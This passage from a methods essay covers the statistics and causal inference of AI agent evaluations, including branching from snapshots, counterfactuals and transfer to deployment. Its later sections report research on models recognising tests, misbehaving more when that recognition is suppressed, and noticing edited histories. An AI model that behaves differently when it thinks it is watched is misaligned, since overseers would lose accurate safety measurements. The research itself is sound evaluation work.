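| 20 | 4.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 0.40% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |

An analyst would need about 3,000 runs without a deletion to claim that the coding agent deletes a needed file in fewer than one run in a thousand.

The limit covers only failures that the analyst would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the doctors looked for them. If the analyst's checking program looks in one folder and the agent deletes files in another, a thousand clean runs provide no evidence about those deletions. If a language model grades the outcomes, more runs reduce chance variation but don't correct the grader's consistent mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges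 and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from such a grader's raw scores.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which often isn't true of published safety results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's denominator counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, so neither number can be used as $n$ in the formula.

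### Fifty branches from one state

Branches from one snapshot show what the agent does from that moment. If the agent wrote "the settings file is corrupt" before the snapshot, all fifty branches include that sentence, so they can't show how often the agent deletes files in conversations without it.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent deletes the file from starting state $i$. Across all the states of interest, these probabilities have a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$, the between-state variance. The within-state variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which equals $\mu(1-\mu) - \sigma_b^2$. If the analyst picks $n$ states at random and runs $k$ branches from each, with fresh random numbers every time, the variance of the average is

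$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}.$$

More branches reduce only the second term. Suppose the mean is 0.5 and the between-state variance is 0.04, so that the deletion rates of most states lie between about 0.3 and 0.7. The within-state variance is then $0.25 - 0.04 = 0.21$, and 1,000 runs give these standard errors:

| How the analyst spends 1,000 runs | Between-state term | Within-state term | Standard error |
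|---|---|---|---|
| 20 states, 50 branches each | 0.00200 | 0.00021 | 0.047 |
| 100 states, 10 branches each | 0.00040 | 0.00021 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 states, 1 branch each | 0.00004 | 0.00021 | 0.016 |

An analyst who pooled all the runs and ignored where they started would calculate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/1000} = 0.016$ in every row. With 20 states, the resulting interval would be a third of the proper width, because the 1,000 branches carry about as much information about the average as 113 runs from separate states. Even an unlimited number of branches from those 20 states would only reduce the standard error to 0.045.

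Tasks in real evaluations can differ more than the states in this example. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave search agents the same questions 64 times each. They measured the intraclass correlation, which is the between-task share of the total variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

In the example above $\rho$ is 0.16. On GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tools, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. A set of $nk$ branches is equivalent to $nk/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$ independent runs, so with a correlation of 0.77, fifty attempts at each of 20 tasks would be equivalent to about 26 independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise using a fixed budget to add tasks before adding attempts per task. They also give a standard error that divides by the total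 number of answers, which is right only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why pooling fails. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for the shared passages.

The simplest remedy is to average the branches from each state and treat the $n$ averages as the data. *SpatialBench* (2025) does this with its three runs of each of 146 biology tasks. Snapshots from different moments of one run also need grouping, because they share a history. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the usual correction still gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few groups. They prefer a Bayesian model that includes the groups explicitly.

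### When to stay with one state

When the question is about a single state, such as why the agent deleted the file in one particular run, the analyst should start every branch from the snapshot before the deletion. Differences between states then don't affect the answer, and the standard error of the estimated deletion rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, where $p$ is the probability that a branch ends in deletion and $k$ is the number of branches.

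*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the listed questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Even for a fixed list of tasks, one attempt at each may be too few. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Depending on which of the ten passes they looked at, an agent's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If the standard deviation between passes is 1.5 points, an analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, with the usual 5% test, needs

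$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1.5^2}{2^2} \approx 9$$

passes for each agent. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes four times as many, about 36.

Running several branches per state can also make sense when preparing a new state takes a lot of compute. If it takes as much compute as running $c$ branches, the variance for a given compute budget is lowest at about $k = \sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$ branches per state. In the example above, $c = 10$ gives seven branches per state, still far fewer than fifty.

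When the analyst compares an edited branch with an unedited one, what matters is how much the edit's effect varies from state to state. Starting both branches from the same state cancels out how often that state leads to deletions anyway. But this pairing can't show whether removing the error message would matter as much in another project, so a general claim about the message still needs many states.

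### Variation between trained agents

A claim about a training method adds another level. If an analyst trains $m$ agents in the same way and tests each from its own $n$ states with $k$ branches, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{mn} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mnk},$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance between agents that differ only in the random numbers used in training. With one agent, the first term stays at $\sigma_a^2$ however long the analyst runs the simulator.

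The grass-and-sand experiment had one agent for each kind of training. Its 1,000 runs are strong evidence that agent A follows the floor, but they amount to a single observation of whether that kind of training usually produces floor-followers. If the experimenters had trained five such agents and all five followed the floor, the Beta interval for the share of floor-followers would still run from 54% to 99.6%. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that averages over a few reinforcement-learning training runs can lead to unstable conclusions.

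Few analysts can train a large language model five times. Analysts who test only one trained model can still make claims about that model, but that evidence alone isn't enough to attribute its behaviour to the training method.

### The leader and the imitator

More runs make an estimate more precise, but they separate two explanations only if the explanations predict different results. The mimic experiment in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* is a clear example. A blue agent and a red agent in a corridor step left or right at the same time. One, the leader, picks a direction at random, and the other tries to match it. The analyst has to find out which one leads.

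Watching doesn't help. The two usually move together, and any table of their joint moves can be written as blue's choice followed by red's response or the other way round:

$$P(B, R) = P(B)\,P(R \mid B) = P(R)\,P(B \mid R).$$

Both explanations fit the log equally well, so an analyst who starts at 0.5 for each stays at 0.5 after any number of runs.

Now the analyst forces red to go left. If blue leads, it ignores red and goes left half the time. If red leads, blue goes left with probability $q$, the rate at which the imitator matches its leader. When blue does go left, Bayes' rule gives

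$$P(\text{blue leads} \mid do(R = \text{left}),\, B = \text{left}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + q}.$$

The published value is 0.361. If blue goes right instead, $1-q$ replaces $q$, and the published value is 0.823. Unforced runs are enough to estimate the rate $q$ because, if red leads, blue responds to red's move in the same way whether red chose it or was forced into it. The forced move is needed to produce an observation for which the two hypotheses make different predictions.

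Both published values imply that the imitator matched about 89% of the time. According to the paper, it samples a random action 10% of the time. A random step between two directions would match by luck half the time, so $q$ should be 0.95, and the two results should be 0.345 and 0.909. The estimate comes from 1,000 runs, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The imitator may have stepped the wrong way in 10% of runs, which would make $q$ 0.90. Either value of $q$ gives the same qualitative answers.

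One forced move leaves plenty of doubt, so the test needs repeating. With $q = 0.9$, each match multiplies the odds that red leads by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. Starting from even odds, five matches in five trials give odds of $1.8^5 \approx 18.9$ to 1, a probability of about 0.95. A mismatch multiplies the odds by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so one mismatch after those five matches would lower the probability to 0.79. Each trial needs its own seed, because five matches from the same seed count as only one.

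The probabilities also cover only the explanations on the list. If neither agent leads and both follow a hidden signal, blue goes left half the time when the analyst forces red's move, just as it would if blue were the leader. Forcing red's move can therefore never separate these explanations. The analyst can separate them by forcing blue's move instead, because red would follow only if blue leads.

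### Choosing what to change

The best intervention is the one on which the remaining explanations disagree most. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured the effect of a sentence in the blackmail experiments, gives the average amount by which one run shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the true explanation. Dividing $\log 19$, the logarithm of the odds at 95%, by the divergence gives a rough number of runs:

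| Chance of the outcome if the true explanation holds | Chance if the rival holds | Runs to reach 95%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | No number is enough |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | About 80 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | About 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

When comparing the reward-follower with the floor-follower in the T-maze, an ordinary run belongs in the first row, and a run with the reward moved to the other arm belongs in the last row.

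A drastic edit is often a poor choice. Suppose the coding agent might be deleting the file because of the error message, because the file's name begins with "old", or because either one is enough. These are made-up predictions for the chance of a deletion under each explanation:

| Edit | Message is the reason | Name is the reason | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the message | 5% | 95% | 95% |
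| Rename the file | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Do both | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Removing the message and renaming the file together would have the largest effect, but all three explanations predict the same result, so that test can't separate them. Removing only the message separates the first explanation from the other two. If the agent still deletes the file, renaming it separates those two. An analyst who tabulates what each explanation predicts for each edit before running anything can also see when two explanations agree in every row. Separating them then requires a new edit, because more runs of the existing edits would not help.

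### Searching, then checking

Analysts rarely begin with a clear list of explanations. They try edits until one seems to change the agent's behavior, and a simulator lets them try so many that one will soon appear to work by chance. Suppose the agent deletes the file half the time and the analyst tries 40 edits that have no effect, with five branches each. The chance that at least one edit shows no deletions, and so appears to prevent them completely, is $1 - (31/32)^{40}$, or about 72%.

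Canale and Soulis had this problem when they collected failed runs for OpsWorld, their simulated back office. They first looked for tasks that an agent failed in at least two of three attempts, which gave them 78 failures. They then had the agent continue five more times from its first irreversible step in each failure, and kept the 62 in which it recovered at most once. When they repeated the search with a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, three failures passed the first test. None passed the second, because the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of its continuations.

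Luck alone could have produced those three. The agent failed 17 of its 210 first attempts, about 8%. If every attempt had the same 8% chance of failing, the probability of at least one more failure in two repeats would be $1 - 0.92^2$, about 15%, so two or three of the 17 would look systematic.

The remedy is to treat anything found in a search as a hunch and test it on new runs. Before starting them, the analyst writes down the edit, the outcome to count, the number of branches and the result that would confirm the hunch. The analyst might write, "Without the message, the agent will delete the file in fewer than 15 of 50 new branches." The number of branches is fixed in advance because an analyst who keeps adding them until the result looks convincing will sometimes stop when chance has inflated the effect. The analyst should estimate the effect from the new runs alone, because the finding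 stood out in the search partly by luck.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) set a 20% tolerance for false alarms in advance, found none on 20 components, and reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. A finer count of the same data gave 0 of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that count as descriptive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, labels its analyses as planned or retrospective, so readers can tell which ones the data might have suggested.

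The kind of new run needed depends on the claim. Runs from the same snapshot with new seeds can confirm that the message matters at that moment. Testing a claim about the agent's general habits also requires new states, and testing a claim about a training method requires newly trained agents. If the prediction fails and the analyst goes back to searching, the runs that refuted it become part of the search, so the next hypothesis has to be tested on new runs.

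## What-if questions about a run that cannot be restored

The tests so far all need the agent to run again from a moment the analyst has recovered. Suppose instead that a support agent at a real shop issued a wrong refund last spring, and the shop wants to know whether it would have done so if it had read the refund policy. What the analyst can still do depends on what is missing:

| Situation | What the analyst can still run |
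|---|---|
| The run took place in the real world | The agent, but not the customer, the bank or the shop as it was that day |
| The agent is proprietary | The agent on new inputs, but without its memory or random numbers |
| The company has withdrawn the model version | Perhaps the shop's software, but not the agent |
| Only a log remains | Nothing |

If the agent itself is missing, the analyst can use the log to infer what kind of agent it was, then predict what that kind would do. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* tries this with an unknown agent and a single recorded run.

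### Predicting from one red reward

The environment has two identical rooms behind two gates, and each room contains a red and a green reward. One gate opens at random, and the run ends when the agent takes a reward. The analyst sees the agent go through the left gate and take the red reward. Would it also have taken red if the right gate had opened? (The paper's text has the right gate open in the recorded run and its table has the left, but the calculation is the same either way.)

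Delétang and colleagues trained two reference agents, one rewarded for taking red and the other for taking green. They ran both to estimate how often each takes each colour, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either kind. Let $A$ be the kind of agent, $D$ the open gate and $R$ the colour taken. If each kind takes its own colour with probability 0.996, Bayes' rule gives

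$$P(A = \text{red} \mid D = \text{left}, R = \text{red}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.996}{0.5 \times 0.996 + 0.5 \times 0.004} = 0.996.$$

Write $R_{D=\text{right}}$ for the colour the agent would have taken with the right gate open. Then

$$P(R_{D=\text{right}} = \text{red} \mid D = \text{left}, R = \text{red}) = 0.996^2 + 0.004^2 = 0.992.$$

The first term covers an agent that prefers red and would take it again. The second covers an agent that prefers green, took red by accident and would have had the same accident in the other room.

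The 0.996 is again the estimate that 250 runs without a miss would produce. If it was calculated that way, the remaining doubt reflects the number of reference runs. With 2,500 runs without a miss, the answer would rise to 0.9992, but the analyst would know nothing more about the unknown agent.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's choices in the two rooms are independent once we know its kind. This hardly matters for such decisive agents, because the answer would be between 0.992 and 1 however the two choices were related. But if each kind took its own colour only 70% of the time, the same formula would give $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, while the true value could be anything from 0.40 to 1, depending on how the agent turns random numbers into choices.

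### When the reference population lacks the right kind

Suppose the unknown agent actually takes red in the left room and green in the right. The correct answer is then almost 0, but an analyst who considers only the two reference kinds will still get 0.992. Adding a third kind changes the answer, even though the log stays the same:

| Kinds of agent, all equally likely beforehand | Probability of red with the right gate open |
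|---|---|
| Prefers red; prefers green | 0.992 |
| The same two, and one with no preference | 0.83 |
| The same two, and one that takes red on the left and green on the right | 0.50 |

If the analyst expected only one agent in a hundred to choose by room, the 0.50 would rise to 0.97. So the answer depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about which agents exist and how common they are.

A longer log helps only if it includes runs in which the two kinds of agent would behave differently. Fifty more runs through the left gate, all ending with red, would not change the 0.50, because an agent that prefers red and one that chooses by room would both produce them. A single run through the right gate would distinguish the two. It could also show that a kind is missing from the list. If the agent took green there, neither reference kind would fit, since each would choose red after the left gate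 and green after the right only about 0.4% of the time. The analyst has to check for a missing kind separately, because Bayes' rule always divides the whole probability among the kinds on the list.

Delétang and colleagues conclude that meaningful counterfactual claims about such an agent require a suitable reference population. For a withdrawn language model, the obvious population is the versions released before and after it, but related models can behave differently, as the two Qwen2.5 models did in ALFWorld. An analyst can test the population by predicting the choices of a version that is still available from those of the other versions, then running it to check the predictions.

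### Dawid's objection

Even with the right population, the meaning of the 0.992 is open to question. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid objects to such claims in general. He argues that we can never observe what would have happened otherwise, and that our conclusions may depend on assumptions about it that we can't check against data. Suppose someone takes an aspirin and their headache goes away. A trial can estimate how often headaches go away with and without aspirin, but it can't show whether this headache would have gone away anyway.

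Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give an example in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be a patient's outcomes with and without the treatment, with 1 for recovery. The share of patients who recover only because of the treatment must satisfy

$$0.28 \le P(Y(1) = 1,\, Y(0) = 0) \le 0.49.$$

At the lower end of the range, the treatment harms nobody, while at the upper end it saves 49% of patients but prevents the recovery of another 21%. Both cases produce the same trial results, so a larger trial wouldn't show which is true, although more information about the patients may narrow the range. Dawid and Senn add that a doctor doesn't need to know which is true, because 49% is better than 21% in either case.

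The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) supports part of the objection. Data can refute a claim about how often patients recover under each treatment, but not a claim about how the same patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related. The 0.992 is the second kind of claim because it concerns two choices in one run, only one of which happened.

We can make a what-if question about such a run testable by turning it into a forecast. We take many agents from the reference population that took red behind the left gate, start a new run for each with the right gate open, and count how many take red. Dawid calls such statements hypotheticals, and complains in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that people often mislabel them as counterfactuals.

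In *Comment* (2000), Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation the earlier sections use, answers Dawid by treating counterfactuals as shorthand for such predictions. He proposes following people through several headaches to see whether those whom aspirin helped once are more likely to benefit again. This test assumes that a person's characteristics stay the same. An agent with fixed weights and a cleared memory meets that condition better than a person does, but the analyst must still have the agent to run a second trial. The second trial also uses new random numbers, so it tests what the agent tends to do, not what it would have done in the recorded run.

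A stronger reply is possible when the mechanism is known code. Dawid and Senn make an exception for systems that are fully deterministic and completely understood, although they consider these very unusual. A simulator with saved random numbers is close to such a system. The analyst can open the other gate, rerun the agent with the same numbers and see which reward it takes. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. He regards counterfactuals as uncontroversial in a deterministic model whose noise variables all stand for something real, and a saved random number meets that requirement. He also names computer programs, including AI systems, as cases where a model can include every relevant cause.

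The unknown agent in the gated room is also a program, so the what-if question about it has a definite answer. But the analyst has neither its weights nor the random numbers it used, so the analyst must rely on two other agents and an assumption about how the choices are related. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge, citing Dawid, that nobody can verify such a counterfactual empirically.

Some what-if questions fall between these cases because an experiment can answer them without restoring anything. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, show which counterfactual probabilities physical experiments can determine. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a useful technique, which is to change the value that some parts of a system receive while the others get the original. At the shop, the agent could read an altered order total while the payment software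 used the real one. This would measure the total's effect through the agent alone, but over many new orders rather than in last spring's run.

### Replacing the tools

If the agent is still available but its surroundings are gone, the analyst can rebuild the conversation from the log, change one message and ask for the next action. This needs no simulator, because the agent chooses that action before its surroundings have to respond. A hosted model may give different answers to the same input, so the analyst should repeat the request many times. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), on questioning decision algorithms after the fact, similarly starts from recorded decisions and avoids questions that require replaying the world after large changes to its past.

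After the agent's first new action, something has to supply the result. There are four common substitutes:

| Substitute | Branches it can answer | Where it must invent a response |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded tool responses | The agent repeats the recorded calls in the same order | A new call, or an old call whose result would now be different |
| Mocked tools, which a programmer writes to imitate the real ones | The agent uses only functions and data that the programmer could rebuild | Records that the log never showed, and other people's reactions |
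| A language model that plays the tools | The log or fixed rules determine every response | Everything else, although it will always produce something |
| A model of the environment learned from many logs | The agent's actions and situations are common in those logs | Combinations that are rare or missing in the logs |

Recorded responses are the most trustworthy, but they can bias the result if the analyst drops the branches that make unrecorded calls. Suppose the analyst runs 100 branches with the refund policy added to the conversation. In 60 of them the agent makes only recorded calls, and it issues the wrong refund in 6 of those. In the other 40 it makes a call with no recorded answer. Reporting a failure rate of 10% would assume that those 40 would have failed at the same rate, even though the agent acted differently in them. The analyst can conclude only that between 6 and 46 of the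 100 branches would have failed. Returning an error message for every unrecorded call would complete all 100 branches, but those 40 would show how the agent behaves when its tools are broken.

Mocked tools work well in a planned experiment, where the mock contains all the data there is. For a past run, the analyst has only the orders that the agent looked up. If the agent checks the customer's previous orders in a new branch, the analyst has to make them up. The analyst can try several plausible order histories, and if the agent makes the same decision with all of them, the missing data doesn't matter much.

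A language model can quickly write a plausible order history, but it may later contradict that history or give the old balance after a refund. Ordinary code can track balances and stock, so that the model has to write only free text such as a customer's reply. The manual check of Bonagiri and colleagues' web-search repairs confirmed most of the successes that a language model had predicted, but it covered only repairs the model had accepted, so it can't show how many good ones the model rejected.

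A learned model has the same problem as the incomplete log in the T-maze. If a manager approved every large refund in the shop's logs, the logs don't show how the payment system handles an unapproved one, but the learned model will still predict a response. The analyst can test any substitute that generates responses by hiding the recorded responses and comparing them with the generated ones, but this test covers only calls that the agent made.

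### Rewording a request after the fact

In their phone-network study, Farzaneh and colleagues combined a real agent with an approximate simulator. A user's request $X$ leads a language model to choose settings $A$. The network returns measurements $Z$, and the model writes a report $Y$:

$$A = f_A(X, U_A), \qquad Z = f_Z(A, U_Z), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y).$$

One way to answer a what-if question about a run that cannot be restored is to change the request and rerun the model and the simulator with the original run's random inputs $U$, as best they can be recovered. This assumes that $U$ doesn't depend on the request. The model's saved Gumbel numbers supply $U_A$ and $U_Y$, provided its weights are also available. A neural network trained on simulated runs estimates $U_Z$ by inferring which values could have produced the recorded measurements.

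The simulator was deliberately simpler than the network. For example, it averaged out rapid changes in signal strength. With fresh random inputs, its average errors were 0.33 for data speed and 0.60 for delay. Inferring the inputs from the recorded run cut both errors roughly in half, which means that much of the accuracy came from the log. A language-model judge compared the written reports with the correct one in 100 cases. It chose the report based on inferred inputs in 92 cases, the one from a fresh run of the network in 8, and the one from the simulator with fresh inputs in none. In a separate test, more realistic simulators gave smaller errors, but some error remained even when the simulator had the same dynamics as the network, because the method still had to estimate $U_Z$.

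Since one prediction may be wrong, the method can also generate a set of possible reports. Let $R$ be the long-run share of cases in which no report in the set is close enough to the correct one. Farzaneh and colleagues choose the rules for keeping reports and for stopping so that

$$P(R \le \epsilon) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of misses that the user will tolerate and $\delta$ is the risk that the calibration data lead to rules that miss more often. They count the misses in calibration cases with known answers. With 150 such cases, $\epsilon = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, a single set of rules passes if it misses at most 8 times. If they tried 20 sets of rules and used the simplest correction for multiple tests, the limit would drop to 5. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate simulator, because the calibration counts actual misses. A poor simulator makes the method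 generate more candidates, and if no set of rules passes, it returns no answer.

The guarantee is an average over cases, so it may not hold for the kind of case the user cares about. If a method misses half the time on a difficult tenth of requests and 5% of the time on the rest, its overall miss rate is 9.5%, which meets a 10% limit. A language model also decides which reports are close enough. The experiments covered changes to four settings, such as the number of phones, with one round of action and response. A coding agent that runs dozens of commands would need an extension that Farzaneh and colleagues leave to future work.

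The calibration also needs the correct answers to 150 what-if questions. Farzaneh and colleagues could get these because their "real" network was a detailed simulation, which they reran with the new request and the old seed. The operator of a physical network can't rerun it this way. They could calibrate the method on a detailed simulation instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulation.

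## Whether a result holds outside the simulator

The experiments so far test only what causes the agent's behaviour in the simulator. An analyst who restores the full state, randomises the edit and runs enough branches can be confident about the cause there, but more simulated runs don't show whether the edit would have the same effect on the agent once it is deployed. For example, removing an error message may stop a coding agent from deleting files in a sandbox, yet make no difference at a company where the agent deletes files for some other reason.

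### Reweighting the results

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call this the problem of transportability. They worked out when an experiment in one setting, together with plain observations from another, determines what the same intervention would do in the second setting. Write $P$ for probabilities in the simulator and $P^*$ for those in deployment, and let $Z$ stand for the features whose mix differs between the two. Splitting the outcome by $Z$ gives

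$$P^*(Y = y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P^*(Y = y \mid do(X = x), Z = z)\, P^*(Z = z \mid do(X = x)).$$

Nobody has run the experiment in deployment, so both factors are unknown. But if the agent responds to the intervention in the same way wherever $z$ is the same, the simulator can supply the first factor. And if the intervention doesn't change $Z$, the other factor is simply how often $z$ occurs in deployment, which a log can show:

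$$P^*(Y = y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y = y \mid do(X = x), Z = z)\, P^*(Z = z).$$

The simulator must also have runs for every $z$ that occurs in deployment. To estimate an edit's effect in deployment, the analyst applies the formula with and without the edit and takes the difference.

In the pick-up experiment from *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, agent B had a success rate of 0.965 in the original test, where every reward was in the southern quadrant, but it did worse elsewhere. If the agent will work in rooms where the reward is equally likely to be in any quadrant, its rates for the north, east, west and south each get a weight of one quarter:

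$$\tfrac14(0.230 + 0.507 + 0.711 + 0.986) \approx 0.61.$$

If half the rewards are in the north and the rest are spread evenly over the other quadrants, the answer is 0.48. To calculate either figure, the analyst needs only the share of rewards in each quadrant and no new runs.

The quadrant has to capture everything that matters about the reward's position. If the agent does worse the farther the reward is from the south, and the real rewards in the north all lie against the far wall, 0.230 is too high for them. Agent B scored 0.965 in the original test but 0.986 when the experimenters moved the reward around within the same quadrant. The gap could be due to chance, or it could be an example of this problem, caused by a different spread of positions.

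The analyst also has to choose features that the intervention doesn't change. Suppose a support agent makes fewer mistakes in short conversations, and reading the refund policy makes its conversations longer. Weighting by the lengths in last month's log would be wrong, because the agent hadn't read the policy in those conversations.

Reweighting can't supply anything the simulator lacks. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers that go into it, so no mix of quadrants can bring the estimate of agent B's success rate below 0.230. If a robot with the same policy reaches the reward only one time in ten because its wheels slip, the simulated rates are wrong for that robot. If colleagues sometimes answer the coding agent's questions at work but nobody does in the sandbox, there is no simulated rate for the answered case to reweight. The analyst has to add the colleagues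 to the simulator or run a small experiment in deployment.

An analyst can catch some of these gaps by predicting something the deployment log already shows, such as the success rate in each quadrant without any edits. A mismatch within a quadrant means something is missing. A match is weaker evidence, because the agent may usually behave the same way in the simulator and in deployment but respond differently to an edit.

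### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent may notice that it is in a simulator. If it thinks so in every simulated run and never in deployment, no simulated run matches deployment on this feature, so the formula has no suitable runs to reweight. The result then carries over only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Many models can tell tests from real use, at least when someone asks them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. In each of three companies' model families, the newest release scored highest, so later models may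 do better still.

These scores are also confounded by which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts. Li and colleagues found that this accounts for 11.25% of the variance in ratings of how much those transcripts look like tests. All the models they compared rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A model would therefore seem better at spotting tests if the real transcripts in its collection came mostly from Claude.

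A model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models tested. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the scenario. Adding detail to a simulated company may therefore help little if the task is one nobody would give an agent.

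It is less clear whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statements that it is being tested have little effect on its behaviour. But *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that such statements inflate measured safety.

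What a model says about being tested is also an unreliable measure of what it believes. If it has already recognised the test and settled on an answer, removing the sentence that mentions the test may change little. Two other experiments tried to change the belief itself. In one, from *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, each prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper takes this as evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested hadn't caused the original bias, since the note would have told a model nothing new if it already believed the prompt was a test.

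*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes the other experiment, which suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more.

Both changes may have done more than alter the belief. A model could read the note as a request to behave well, and suppressing a feature for suspicious content might make a model less cautious in general. An analyst could check the note by comparing its effect with that of an equally long note requesting good behaviour without mentioning a test. Still, these results justify measuring the effect for each agent instead of assuming it is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

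### Agents that notice an edited history

Editing an agent's history can also reveal to the agent that it is in an experiment. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using questions about harmless preferences that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's side of the conversation, let the model continue, and then asked it whether any of the earlier text had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported an insertion when there was none.

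Models rarely mention inserted text unless asked. When Wang and colleagues replaced a reply in an ordinary conversation and told 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on it. But a model can react without saying so. When a preference was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from it in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it still identified the text as its own. So if an analyst edits an agent's reasoning and its choice doesn't change, the agent may have returned to its usual preference.

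Wang and colleagues also inserted text that agreed with the model's preference. This is a useful control for any edited history because it adds words the agent didn't write while keeping the position the agent already favored. If the agent also reacts to this text, the analyst can't attribute the effect of the original edit to its content.

Some cues come from the software, which in one test left hidden tags in messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing the tags changed how often it disowned the text. The tags were invisible in the ordinary transcript, so an analyst should compare the raw text that reaches the model before and after an edit.

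Text that a model didn't write can also affect its confidence. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Each of five models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading other models' replies to the same questions. The difference was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Pasting another model's words into an agent's history may therefore make its next action less predictable, regardless of their content. This is another reason to draw replacement text from the agent itself, as Macar and colleagues did.

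### Continuing real conversations

The most direct way to make a simulator look real is to build it from records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Other models then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

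In a separate request, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real conversations and far below the 98.9% to 100% for traditional evaluations. However, GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in these conversations itself. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation, which may look less natural to it. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original author persist even when another model rewrites the last nine messages.

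For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while estimates from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model, but they were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially.

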